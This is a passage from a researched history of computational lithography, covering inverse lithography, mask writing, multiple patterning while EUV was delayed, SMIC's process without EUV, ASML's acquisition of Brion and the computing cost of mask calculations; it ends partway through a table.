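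Intel, which sponsored university research on ILT, introduced its own version in 2007. Intel reduced the computation by using large pixels, 100 nm wide on the mask (25 nm on the wafer), each with one of two phases. A full scanner field still contains about 1.4 trillion of these pixels. Because the pixels were smaller than the 193 nm wavelength, the thickness of the mask strongly affected the light, and Intel had to develop a model of this effect too.

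Intel made an experimental mask for a 65 nm processor, and the review reports yields comparable to conventional production. The test showed that a computed mask could produce working chips, but it gave chipmakers little reason to change their process, since OPC already achieved similar yields. The mask's coarse pixels also limited how accurately Intel could place edges.

### Why chipmakers used it only on difficult spots

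By 2010, Luminescent, Intel and a startup called Gauda had all corrected full chips with ILT. The calculation took about ten times as long as OPC, not counting the extra steps that a full chip required.

One of those steps was joining the pieces. OPC software can correct areas of a chip on separate processors and put the results together, because its corrections are small and neighbouring areas agree closely at their boundary. With ILT, several masks are often almost equally good, so two processors can produce different ones, and an assist feature on one side of a boundary may have no counterpart on the other. Engineers had to recompute wide strips along the boundaries, which could nearly double the running time and create new mismatches at the edges of the strips.

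Writing the mask was just as serious an obstacle. Most mask shops used variable-shaped-beam writers, which expose one rectangle at a time with an electron beam. Writing time depends on the number of rectangles, called shots. A straight bar may need only one shot, while a curved bar needs many small ones to approximate its outline in steps. Engineers at ASML and Nippon Control System estimated that a full mask with such curves would take 95 hours to write.

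OPC was already making masks take longer to write. Average writing times rose from 8 hours in 2001–2005 to 10 hours in 2007–2012, and reached 24 hours or more in the 2010s, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Engineers could convert ILT's curves into simpler right-angled shapes, but this changed the printed image, so the software had to optimize the mask again. The new mask also had to meet the mask shop's limits on the width and spacing of shapes. Simplifying the shapes lost some of the process window that had made ILT attractive.

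Even with unlimited computing power, full-chip curvilinear ILT would not have been practical between about 2005 and 2016, because mask shops would still have needed several days to write each mask. Chipmakers instead used ILT on hotspots, the small areas where OPC gave poor results. This kept both the computation and the number of extra shots manageable.

### A full chip in a day or two

In 2016 IMS Nanofabrication, a unit of Intel, introduced a mask writer with 262,144 small electron beams. The machine exposes the mask as a grid of pixels and controls each beam separately, so a curve takes no longer to write than a rectangle. Semiconductor Engineering reports a constant writing time of 12 hours or less for any mask. For chipmakers with this machine, computing time was now the main obstacle to inverse lithography.

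D2S, which had bought Gauda in 2014, presented a system in 2019 that addressed it using graphics processors (GPUs), which apply the same operation to many pixels at once. Moving the older programs to GPUs had not been enough, because the pieces of the chip still did not match at their boundaries. D2S instead kept the data for the whole chip in the memory of a machine with dozens of GPUs. After each round, the system updated the full chip before any GPU began the next. Neighbouring areas therefore developed together, and no one had to repair mismatches at the end.

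D2S reported that a full chip took a day or two to compute and about 12 hours to write on a multibeam machine. Working with the memory maker Micron, it printed wafers over a range of focus and dose and compared them with wafers made using Micron's production OPC. With ILT, contact holes stayed within 10% of their target size over a range more than twice as large.

These tests used memory patterns, which are much more regular than most logic circuits, so they do not show that a processor would gain as much. Some of the gain may also come from optimizing for several focus settings rather than from curved shapes. OPC can do this too, although it has less freedom to change the mask. The tests did not measure whether Micron needed fewer test wafers or engineers to develop its process.

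In 2020 D2S showed that computing could also solve part of the mask-writing problem. Its software let rectangular shots overlap and simulated the effect of each set of shots on both the mask and the wafer. One set of test patterns needed just over a million shots with the usual method. Overlapping shots cut that to about half a million, and optimizing them for the wafer image brought it below 250,000. OPC for the same patterns needed about 200,000 shots. Micron then wrote a curvilinear mask on an older single-beam machine.

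More computing made the older writers usable for some 193 nm masks. EUV masks have denser patterns and tighter tolerances and would still need too many shots, so they remain better suited to multibeam writers. When D2S introduced these methods, single-beam machines still made most production masks, and the number of multibeam writers also limited how quickly ILT could spread.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

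By 2025 some chipmakers used curvilinear ILT in production, but full-chip use was still at an early stage. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025), Chan-Uk Jeon said chipmakers' own mask shops were using it on hotspots. Jeon is chief technology officer of the mask maker Tekscend and previously led mask development at Samsung. He said hotspot use seemed to be spreading to independent mask shops, while full-chip ILT "takes a bit more time for both". The 2026 review also describes hotspot repair and full-chip trials, and attributes the slow adoption to long running times, difficult mask making, model calibration and a conservative market.

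Computing time is again a major obstacle for EUV. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* that GPUs cut ILT running times from weeks to days for older, deep-ultraviolet scanners, but they consider the times still too long for widespread use in EUV volume production. EUV models need a finer grid, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. Curved outlines also slow the geometric operations that follow the simulation. The team works at NVIDIA and imec, and NVIDIA benefits from attention to the computing problem because it sells cuLitho, a software library for speeding up these calculations.

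Industry surveys give a less certain picture. The eBeam Initiative, a trade group that D2S manages, surveys people across the industry each year. TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth* reports that in 2022 more than 90% believed chipmakers consistently used ILT on at least a few critical layers of production chips. But Semiconductor Digest (2024) puts agreement that some critical layers of leading-edge nodes were using ILT at only 35% in 2022 and 55% in 2024. The gap suggests that the wording strongly affects the answers. The answers are opinions rather than counts of masks, and neither question separates ILT use on hotspots from use on full chips.

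In the 2025 survey, 77% of respondents expected leading mask shops to be able to handle at least a limited number of curvilinear masks in volume production by the end of 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market* (2025). Curvilinear masks do not require full-chip ILT, since OPC software can also produce simple curves. But some chipmakers have corrected full chips with ILT without publishing the results, so full-chip ILT may be more widely used than the public evidence shows.

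Mask shops also have to handle much larger files. A curve stored as many short straight segments takes far more space than a rectangle, and inspection software must compare all that detail with the finished mask. Formats that store curves directly made files two to eight times smaller in tests, but programs throughout the mask-making process must be able to read them. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) still lists data size as a key challenge.

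Curved masks are now in demand for both older and newer scanners. One participant in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i* (2024) described using curvilinear ILT to keep as many layers as possible on 193 nm immersion scanners rather than move them to EUV. The newest EUV scanners have a larger aperture and tolerate less focus error, and the lithography consultant Harry Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering in 2025 that he expected curvilinear ILT to become "a practical necessity" for them.

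## Printing smaller features while EUV was late

The first products with EUV-made chips reached customers in 2019, more than ten years later than the industry had once expected. In the meantime, chipmakers kept printing smaller features with 193 nm light. Better mask calculations helped, but so did putting water under the lens, using several masks for one layer, and making extra lines by depositing and etching films.

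### Why EUV was late

In the late 1990s the industry expected EUV at the 65 nm node, around 2005 or 2006, according to Nanowerk (2014). The date then kept slipping. SemiWiki reports that forecasters in 2003 expected EUV in 2009, those in 2005 expected it in 2011, and those in 2006 expected it in 2013. The industry's shared plan, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Lithography* (ITRS, 2007), placed EUV at a half-pitch of 22 nm, which it expected memory chips to reach in about 2016, or possibly at 32 nm, in about 2013. In *Extreme ultraviolet lithography's path to manufacturing*, Levinson (2009) still thought 2013 possible.

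ASML shipped prototype EUV machines in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010, according to its history *Making EUV*. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that ASML shipped what it called production-ready machines in 2013, but that the first devices with EUV-made chips appeared only in 2019. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (2019) says volume production on its first EUV process, N7+, began in the second quarter of that year.

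The main cause of the delay was a shortage of light. An EUV source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the resulting plasma emits the light. The resist needs a certain dose, so a weak source means slow exposures and few wafers per hour. ITRS called for more than 180 W. In 2013 the source maker Cymer reported 40–55 W, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab*. A later report, *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*, describes source power as the primary roadblock and cites 250 W, at which an exposure takes a fifth as long as at 50 W. *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011) blames under-investment in source development, and ASML eventually bought Cymer. Engineers also had to reduce defects in the masks, keep the mirrors clean and find suitable resists, and better mask software could do little about these problems or the weak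 source.

The table lists some processes that chipmakers put into production without EUV. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. For Intel's processes down to 22 nm, the dates come from Singh (2011), in *Litho and Design*, and the patterning methods come mainly from TechInsights' *Technology Roadmap Intel Processors* (2014).

| Process | Year | Gate pitch | Patterning with 193 nm light |
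|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 65 nm | 2005 | 220 nm | Dry |
| Intel 45 nm | 2007 | 160 nm | Dry, with two masks for the gates |
| Intel 32 nm | 2009 | 112.5 nm | Immersion, double patterning |
| Intel 22 nm | 2011 | 90 nm | Immersion, double patterning |
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 70 nm | Immersion, double patterning |
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 57 nm | Immersion, multiple patterning |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 54 nm | Immersion, up to quadruple patterning |

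Some wires and other parts of the transistors had even tighter pitches. A single immersion exposure cannot print a grating with a pitch below about 71 nm, and SemiWiki puts the practical limit at about 80 nm.

### Water under the lens

Dry scanners reached a numerical aperture of about 0.93. Water, with a refractive index of 1.44 at this wavelength, raises the aperture to about 1.35 for almost the same cone of light, which reduces the smallest possible half-pitch from 52 nm to 36 nm.

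Water also makes the scanner more tolerant of focus errors. Light that forms a given pattern travels through water at a smaller angle from the vertical, so the beams fall out of step more slowly as the focus drifts. ITRS gives the relation:

depth of focus = k3 × wavelength / (n sin²(θ/2))

Here k3 depends on the process, n is the refractive index and θ is the angle of the outermost rays in air or water. For a pattern that needs an aperture of 0.9, θ is 64 degrees in air but 39 degrees in water. The depth of focus is about 1.8 times as large in water.

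Most of the work of introducing immersion was physical. Engineers had to keep bubbles out of the water, prevent stains on the wafer and develop resists or protective coatings that could withstand the water. Mask software also had to account for polarization, which early OPC programs had ignored. ITRS listed vector simulation of the light's electric field and corrections for polarization. It also included hoped-for lens materials and fluids with refractive indices above 1.65, but chipmakers never put a system using them into production.

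### Splitting a layer between masks

Because lenses with a larger numerical aperture were not coming, chipmakers had to pattern the densest layers in several steps. Zimmerman (2009), in *Double patterning lithography*, called this the clear choice for half-pitches of 32 and 22 nm, given the state of the alternatives.

Exposing the same resist through two masks, which ITRS calls double exposure, does not overcome the resolution limit. Suppose the first mask produces a brightness of 1 + cos(2πx/p), where p is the pitch, and the second, shifted by half a pitch, produces 1 − cos(2πx/p). An ordinary resist adds the two doses, which total 2 everywhere, so no lines appear. Double exposure is still useful for patterns that each exposure can resolve, for example when vertical and horizontal lines need differently shaped light.

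Double patterning adds an etch between the exposures. Engineers print half the trenches and etch them into a hard film. They coat the wafer with new resist, print the other half between the first trenches, and etch again. Two gratings with an 80 nm pitch can combine into one with a 40 nm pitch. Each exposure stays within the limit, but the finished pattern has an effective k1 of 0.14.

The second mask must line up very closely with the first. Suppose the two masks print alternate lines, each 32 nm wide, with gaps of 32 nm. If the second mask is 6 nm off to one side, every line still has the right width, but the gaps alternate between 26 and 38 nm. For this half-pitch, ITRS allowed an alignment error (overlay) of 6.4 nm between different layers, but a line-width error of only 2.6 nm. When alignment helps set the size of a feature, it has to meet a limit close to 2.6 nm. Singh adds that misalignment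 can change a transistor's current by making its two sides unequal.

Software first has to decide which shapes go on which mask. It represents each shape as a point and joins two points if their shapes are too close to print on the same mask. It then gives each point one of two colours, one for each mask, so that joined points have different colours. The program can start by colouring any point, then give its neighbours the other colour and work outwards. This takes little computing even for a large layout.

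Some layouts have no solution with two colours. The smallest is three features that are all too close to one another. Suppose three contact holes lie at the corners of a triangle with 60 nm sides, and holes on the same mask must be at least 80 nm apart. Two of the holes can go on different masks, but the third is too close to both to share a mask with either. Any larger ring with an odd number of conflicts also has no solution, as with the two phases of a phase-shifting mask.

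A designer can move one of the holes, or the chipmaker can pay for another mask. Software can also divide a long shape into two overlapping pieces and put them on different masks, though misalignment may weaken the join. With three masks, the colouring problem becomes much harder, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. In 2007 the ITRS still listed software that could split arbitrary designs between two masks, apply OPC and check the result as a difficult challenge. Double patterning of irregular logic circuits depended on such software as well as on the scanner.

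### Making lines from deposited films

Chipmakers can also double the number of lines without a second exposure. In self-aligned double patterning, they print temporary lines at a pitch of, for example, 80 nm and etch them to a width of 20 nm. They cover the lines with a film 20 nm thick, then etch straight down, which leaves film only on the sides of the lines. Removing the temporary lines leaves two strips of film, called spacers, for each line, so the pitch is now 40 nm. Repeating the process on the spacers with a thinner film reduces the pitch to 20 nm.

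The film's thickness sets the width of the spacers, so the spacers can be very uniform. Errors in the temporary lines change the gaps between the spacers instead. If each temporary line is 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm.

This method suits regular lines better than arbitrary shapes. The film forms a closed loop around each temporary line, so chipmakers need further masks to cut the loops and remove unwanted pieces. Deposition and etching double the number of lines, while software works out which temporary lines and cuts will leave the intended pattern and corrects each mask for optical distortion.

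### Intel's dry 45 nm process

Most of the industry was preparing to use immersion at the 45 nm node. Michael Tittnich of the research centre Albany NanoTech said in Design News' *Tomorrow's Lithography* that he did not think dry 193 nm scanners could reach 45 nm features in volume production. But Intel started making its 45 nm processors on dry scanners in 2007.

The name of the node makes this sound harder than it was. In *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors, Strained Silicon*, Mistry, Allen and colleagues give a pitch of 160 nm for the gates and the first three wiring layers, which is a half-pitch of 80 nm. For a dry lens with an aperture of 0.93:

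k1 = 80 × 0.93 / 193 = 0.39

This k1 was demanding but well above the minimum of 0.25. An immersion lens with a numerical aperture of 1.2 would have allowed an easier k1 of 0.50.

To make up for the smaller aperture, Intel used two masks for the gates, one to print long parallel lines and another to cut them. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel also used alternating phase-shifting masks and changed its design rules so that nearly all the lines in the lowest layers ran in one direction. OPC then corrected the remaining distortions.

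Intel chose this route to save money. Mistry and colleagues say the critical layers used dry lithography "for low cost", and Singh, who directed computational lithography at Intel, wrote, "What matters is Best Total Cost". He compared the forecast cost of printing critical layers with dry and immersion scanners. The comparison assumed equal yields, so it could not show whether the dry process would lose more chips to defects. However, Mistry and colleagues report that the process reached mature yield two years after its predecessor, in line with Intel's usual schedule. Intel's poster *Computational Lithography* (2007) describes the general approach as using existing scanners "beyond their designed capabilities".

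The saving lasted for one node. On the same dry lens, the 112.5 nm gate pitch of Intel's 32 nm process would have required a k1 of 0.27, and Intel switched to immersion. Some ASML customers wanted to go further with dry machines. Levenson describes a scanner ASML offered them that reached a half-pitch of 40 nm by exposing each wafer twice. It needed overlay of 4 nm, so the limit on dry printing was by then largely mechanical.

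### The masks that multiple patterning added and EUV removed

In 2010 Yan Borodovsky, who directed advanced lithography at Intel, estimated that printing a simple layout with immersion alone would take five masks and five exposures at the dimensions expected for 2015, according to Nikon Precision's *Intel Sr. Fellow Recommends Complementary Solutions for ArF Extension*. If Intel printed the lines with immersion and cut them with EUV or an electron beam, he estimated, no critical layer would need more than two of either.

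His colleague Mark Bohr said in EE Times' *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips* that immersion lithography at the 10 nm node would need quadruple patterning for some layers but that "it's still economical". He expected the process in 2015 or later.

Extra masks also slow down development. Each mask takes 1 to 1.5 days in the fab, so a layer that needs four masks instead of one adds roughly 3 to 4.5 days to every learning cycle. Each extra mask can also introduce defects. If each one spoiled 0.5% of the chips, twelve extra masks would spoil about 6%.

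EUV reversed some of this. AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that TSMC could print wires at a 46 nm pitch in one EUV exposure, where a 193 nm scanner needed four masks. *TSMC: N7+ EUV Process Technology in High Volume* (Shilov, 2019) reports that the N7+ process used EUV on up to four layers. If each of the four layers had previously needed four masks, EUV would have removed twelve masks. TSMC says only that N7+ has fewer masking layers and controls variation better. The yield of N7+ was similar to that of the older N7 process.

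### SMIC without EUV

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is a second test case, because the Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell EUV scanners to Chinese firms. SMIC has continued to use immersion lithography, and it makes the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones with its most advanced process, N+3.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports measurements from taking the chip apart. It calculates a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a process that uses some EUV. SMIC's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, and their shape suggests quadruple patterning. The next two wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which is consistent with double patterning.

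SMIC has therefore matched the density of a process that TSMC's customers were preparing designs for in 2019 and 2020. It did so partly through layout, for example by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the transistor, which N6 does not do. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that N+3 remains well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

The evidence on yield and cost is less exact. Ahmad and Wagner judge that N+3 does not match N6 in cost or maturity, but they give no cost per wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* notes that TechInsights had warned of yield problems, and explains that the yield of fine wiring can collapse suddenly once alignment errors exceed what the design can tolerate. SMIC can evidently make enough working chips for a commercial phone, but this does not show that the process would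 be profitable for a company free to buy EUV machines.

Further shrinking looks harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's first 5 nm process. To reach that density, SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on more wiring layers, at higher cost and with less room for error.

### Dividing the credit

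Two wiring layers allow a rough calculation of what each technique contributed. The layer called metal 1 had a pitch of 160 nm in Intel's 45 nm process and has a pitch of 38 nm in SMIC's N+3, a reduction by a factor of 4.2. If the lenses had apertures of 0.93 and 1.35, immersion accounts for a factor of 1.45. Spacers account for a factor of 2, since the scanner only has to print a pitch of 76 nm. The rest comes from the fall in k1 from 0.39 to 0.27:

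160 / 38 = 1.45 (aperture) × 2 (spacers) × 1.45 (k1)

In this calculation, computing contributes only to the last factor, k1, and other things contribute to it too. ITRS attributes k1 to the resist and to control of the scanner and process, as well as to mask adjustments. SMIC's 32.5 nm wires depend even less on a low k1. With quadruple patterning, the scanner prints a pitch of 130 nm at a k1 of 0.45, which is easier than what Intel had to do in 2007. The whole gain comes from immersion and two rounds of deposition and etching.

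The formula leaves out contributions that its factors depended on. Without overlay control, the cuts would have landed on the wrong lines. Engineers also could not have divided billions of shapes among masks and corrected each mask by hand, so computing was necessary for the later 193 nm processes, even though most of the reduction in pitch came from physical changes.

Chipmakers treated these methods as a temporary substitute for EUV. When Bohr was defending quadruple patterning, Intel had already agreed to invest $4.1 billion in ASML, partly to advance EUV. TSMC began production of its N7 process without EUV and introduced it about a year later. China has also pursued the hardware, and the encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that it had developed a prototype EUV system. Computing helped the industry postpone EUV scanners for several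 nodes, but the growing number of masks gave chipmakers a stronger reason to want them.

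## ASML buys Brion and links computation to the scanner

In the early 2000s, chipmakers mostly bought their scanners and their mask software from different companies. ASML already sold some mask-optimization software when it agreed, on 19 December 2006, to buy Brion Technologies, a Californian supplier of mask software, for $270 million in cash, or about €203 million (ASML, 2006). It completed the purchase on 8 March 2007 and kept Brion as a subsidiary under its existing chief executive (ASML, 2007). New scanners ordered that quarter cost €15.2 million on average (ASML, 2007), so Brion cost about as much as 13 of them.

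In a presentation filed the day it announced the purchase, ASML (2006) told customers to expect more masks that worked the first time, faster production ramps and higher yields. It told shareholders that mask software was a fast-growing market. It also expected the combined products to move new chip designs to advanced nodes sooner, "accelerating market demand for our leading-edge scanners". By contrast, National Semiconductor had hoped in 1998 that mask corrections would keep its old scanners in use for longer.

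### What Brion sold

Brion started in 2002. By the time of the sale it had more than 120 employees, and eight of the ten largest chipmakers were customers. Its product, Tachyon, simulated a whole chip before the mask shop made the mask. Tachyon could check a corrected layout for places that would print badly and could also calculate the corrections. Brion (2007) claimed to lead the world market for checking, but said only that it was expanding rapidly in OPC.

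Brion sold Tachyon's hardware and software as one system. Each rack combined ordinary IBM servers with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation. Many OPC programs calculated the image from the corners of the polygons in the layout. Tachyon instead converted the layout into pixels and used fast Fourier transforms, a quick way to calculate convolutions. Cong and Zou (2009) compare the two methods in *FPGA-Based Hardware Acceleration of Lithographic Aerial Image Simulation*. The pixel method takes the same time however many shapes an area contains, so it is faster than the polygon method on very dense layers and slower on sparser ones.

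Brion reported that a unit with two processors and four FPGAs ran 20 times as fast as a unit with one processor. Cong and Zou of the University of California, Los Angeles, achieved a 15-fold gain with FPGAs and the polygon method, which makes Brion's figure plausible. Jim Wiley, a technical director at Brion, told the trade journalist Debra Vogler that the company had considered graphics chips for its 2007 system but still preferred FPGAs. That system used up to 256 kernels to calculate the image, whereas earlier systems typically used 64. By then Brion had built more than 50 racks, and over 20 chipmakers used them to check designs.

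Better general-purpose chips also made Tachyon faster. Vogler (2008) reports in *Brion powers up to meet DPT challenges at 32nm-22nm* that the next version ran about 2.5 times as fast per rack. New quad-core processors alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, and other changes, including faster FPGAs, added the remaining factor of 1.5. The time for a job covering one square centimetre fell from 12 hours to between 4 and 5. If time scales with area, a full scanner field of 8.6 cm² would have taken about 103 hours on the old system and 41 on the new one.

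### Scanner data in the mask model

A mask model needs a description of the scanner. In the imaging formula that OPC programs use, the function T contains this description:

T(f, g) = ∫ S(s) P(s + f) P*(s + g) ds

S(s) is the brightness of the light source in direction s. P describes the lens. It is zero for light that misses the aperture, and for light that passes through, its phase gives the delay caused by lens errors (aberrations) or a change of focus. A general model assumes an ideal source and lens. With S and P measured on a real machine, the same software can predict what that machine will print.

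The software can also choose the scanner's settings. Two scanners of the same type print slightly differently because no two lenses or light sources are identical. A mask corrected for one may print less well on the other, and a factory may have to make a product on only one machine. In December 2008 ASML (2008) announced LithoTuner, which adjusts the aperture, dose and illumination of each scanner so that they print alike. One version used Brion's software to search the whole chip for the patterns most sensitive to these differences.

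ASML claimed that LithoTuner matched scanners 30–70% better than existing methods. A director at TSMC confirmed an improvement but gave no figure. *Improved fab CDU with FlexRay and LithoTuner* (Shao, Oorschot and colleagues, 2011) reports a more useful test, in which the software was used to reduce line-width errors caused by a pattern's surroundings. The simulation predicted a 39% reduction, and the experiment gave 33%. The simulation was good enough to choose useful settings, but it overestimated the gain, and measuring the overestimate required an experiment on wafers.

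### Choosing the light and the mask together

Source-mask optimization (SMO) adjusts both the brightness of the source in each direction and the shapes on the mask in a single calculation. Rosenbluth, Bukofsky and colleagues (2002), most of them at IBM, explain in *Optimum mask and source patterns to print a given shape* why this works better than optimizing the source or the mask alone.

When light strikes a repeating pattern on the mask straight on, a lens that collects three of the diffracted beams takes in one at the centre and one on each side. If the mask can only block light or shift it by half a wave, the two side beams must mirror each other, so the designer can set only two of the three beams independently. When the light arrives at an angle, the lens collects an off-centre group of beams, and the designer can set all three independently. Light from one side alone would shift the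 image sideways as the focus drifts, but equal light from the mirrored direction cancels the shift.

The IBM team estimates that tilted light typically gives the designer about twice as many independent beams. But the mask must be designed for that light, and it might print something quite unlike the target under straight-on light. A search that changes only the mask or only the source can therefore get stuck. Suppose an ordinary mask and source give a process window of 10 units. Changing only the source reduces it to 8 and changing only the mask reduces it to 6, so a program that tests one change at a time would keep the original pair, even though changing both would raise the window to 30.

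For a given mask, finding the source is the easier part. The brightness of the image is:

I(x) = Σj sj |Aj(x)|²

Here sj is the brightness of source region j, and Aj is the light wave that reaches the wafer from that region. Doubling sj doubles that region's contribution. The IBM program divides the source into regions, 53 in one example, so that all points within a region send the same beams through the lens. If the beams from the mask are held fixed, the program can then find the best source by linear programming, a standard method guaranteed to find the best answer.

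The mask is harder because its beams interfere with one another, which creates many solutions that are better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. The team estimates that a program would need about 40 million starting points to check them all, even for a small pattern. The team's method instead solves a simplified version of the whole problem, refines the result with a more complete model and then calculates mask shapes that produce the chosen beams.

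### A test on wafers

The team tested the method on a layer of memory capacitors, using 248 nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.68. The target was a dense array of rectangles, each 130 nm wide and 247 nm long. The team measured the process window as an area by adding up the acceptable dose range across the focus range. For example, a pattern that tolerated a 10% dose range throughout a 0.7 µm focus range would score 7 %·µm.

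In simulation, conventional methods scored 7 %·µm with reasonable contrast, or 16 with contrast too low for practical use, while SMO scored 45. The calculated mask looked nothing like the target, and the printed rectangles fell between the mask's openings.

On real wafers, SMO achieved about 7 %·µm, less than a sixth of the simulated value. The result fell short partly because the team shaped the light with a simple perforated stop, which reproduced the calculated source poorly. The simulation had also assumed a perfect lens. Even so, SMO made the pattern printable in one exposure. Conventional methods could not do this within tolerance, so chipmakers would have had to print alternate rows separately.

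SMO also has to find a source that suits the whole chip, because a scanner normally uses the same source for everything on a mask. The IBM program could optimize only patterns that repeat within about a micrometre, so later software optimizes the source for selected difficult patterns and then corrects the rest of the chip for that source. A shared source cannot give a larger process window than the most difficult pattern would have with its own ideal source. *Extending SMO into the lens pupil domain* points out that SMO also cannot correct phase errors caused by the thickness of the mask. Its remedy is to add a deliberate aberration to the lens, which recovers some of the lost focus range.

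### A light source made of mirrors

Scanners of the time shaped their light with diffractive optical elements, plates that were each made for one source shape. A new shape took weeks to produce. In July 2009, ASML introduced FlexRay, which replaces the plate with an array of adjustable mirrors (ASML, 2009). Montgomery (2009) reports that FlexRay could form a new shape in minutes, with an initial setup of around 10 minutes. According to ASML (2010), chipmakers using SMO needed many complex source shapes, first in research and later in production.

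Imec supplied wafer data during FlexRay's development. *Imec, ASML demonstrate potential of 193nm immersion lithography with freeform illumination* (2010) describes how imec then used Brion's SMO software and FlexRay to print the contact and metal layers of a 22 nm memory cell. Imec found that standard illumination could not print the pattern as well, because the best source had spots in positions that a standard source could not reproduce. The new source widened the process window, but the layers still needed double patterning and its extra masks.

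*Improvement of lithography process by using a FlexRay illuminator for memory applications* (2011) reports a test on a memory layer where resist was known to peel off in certain spots. With FlexRay and a source chosen by Brion's software, the range of usable focus was up to 50% larger than with an older ASML illuminator, and the defects disappeared. The comparison shows the value of a more flexible source, but not how much came from optimizing the source and mask together, since the researchers also optimized the source alone.

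### Feedback from measured wafers

Even a well-chosen setting becomes less accurate as a scanner drifts. ASML's BaseLiner, introduced alongside FlexRay, corrects this drift. The factory adds monitor wafers to the production sequence and exposes them through a mask with special marks. A separate instrument measures the marks every day, and software calculates how far focus and alignment have moved from their reference values. If part of the pattern prints 3 nm too far to the right, the scanner can shift later exposures there 3 nm to the left. Previously, a machine that drifted too far had to stop for recalibration.

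BaseLiner uses extra wafers, but each measurement improves many production wafers. FlexRay instead shortens the wait between physical trials. Suppose engineers want to try five source shapes, each based on the result of the last. If a new optical element takes three weeks to make, they would wait 15 weeks for parts. With FlexRay's mirrors, changing the shapes would take less than an hour in total, at 10 minutes each, although the engineers would still have to print and measure wafers every time. Faster trials may also encourage them to run more.

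Full-chip simulation more plausibly replaces physical work, because it can find a fault before anyone makes the mask. Montgomery reports that ASML aimed to reduce both test wafers and repeated masks, and that a new set of masks could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take several weeks. But ASML did not publish before-and-after counts of wafers or masks. The measured results show wider process windows and better-matched scanners, which could lead to fewer trials or allow chipmakers to attempt harder patterns.

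### Competition

By July 2010, ASML was selling every leading-edge scanner with at least one product from its "holistic lithography" range, which included mask software, programmable illumination and measurement (ASML, 2010). This shows how widely customers adopted the range, but not how much of ASML's revenue came from software. Some customers committed in advance to using the software and hardware together. Toshiba, for example, chose Brion as a preferred supplier and planned to use its SMO software with ASML's programmable source (ASML, 2009).

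Brion's fast hardware did not give it a lasting monopoly. Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, used the Cell processor to speed up its own OPC software. Its engineers Word and Zhang reported that special hardware could make some simulations up to 30 times faster, and that better algorithms and code had tripled the software's speed in two years. Synopsys bought Luminescent's inverse lithography business in 2012. Synopsys' *Accelerating Computational Lithography and Chip Design with NVIDIA* describes its later work with NVIDIA on faster mask calculations.

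Access to the scanner is harder for a software company to copy. In 2008 ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, claimed that only ASML could combine computational lithography with detailed knowledge of the scanner. But the chipmaker GlobalFoundries worked on similar methods with Nikon, a rival scanner maker, and found that a freeform source and adjusted OPC significantly widened the range of usable focus at the 28 nm node. A chipmaker could therefore get many of the same benefits without buying its scanner and software from the same company.

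ASML still sells its scanners, measuring instruments and software as parts of one system, and ASML's *Moore's Law* predicts that machine learning will improve its models of printing and measurement. Long running times still hinder the use of inverse lithography in EUV production, so suppliers of mask software still compete on computing speed, as Brion did when ASML bought it.

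## The computing bill for masks and the move to GPUs

In 2023 TSMC was using about 40,000 servers to calculate masks, and they drew 35 MW of power. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond* reports these figures from NVIDIA, which hoped to replace those servers with its GPUs. One of those GPUs, the H100, takes 89 masks to make.

### Why each node needs more computing

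Singh lists six reasons why a new node needs more computing. The chip has more shapes per square millimetre, more of its layers need correction, and the corrections add more small features. The software also has to calculate more precisely, the models have to describe the process more accurately, and the corrections take longer to converge.

These increases multiply. Suppose a new node has 1.8 times as many shapes and 1.2 times as many corrected layers, needs 1.25 times as many rounds of correction, and takes 1.3 times as long to simulate each shape. The total work is then about 3.5 times as large.

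Much of the extra work comes from added physics. Buehler-Garcia (2026) shows in *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI* that the models for each node keep the effects included for the last one and add more. Models for 193 nm light already had to include mask thickness, immersion and the three-dimensional shape of the resist, and EUV added stray light (flare) and random variation. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons, and chance differences in where they land begin to matter. Buehler-Garcia is an executive at Synopsys, which sells mask software.

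### What the published figures show

The published figures on demand measure different things. Word and Zhang (2010) made a projection for Mentor Graphics and reported run times they had achieved. Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports the company's own computing for tapeout, when a finished design goes to the mask makers. IBM Research's *IBM and Synopsys demonstrate EUV OPC workload runs 11 000 cores* and NVIDIA (2024) give typical sizes for a single job.

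| Source | What it covers | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and Zhang | OPC computing, 65 nm to 22 nm | 1,000 times as much if methods stay the same | Projection |
| Word and Zhang | OPC run time, 65 nm to 22 nm | Under 10 times as long, with better methods and hardware | Reported result |
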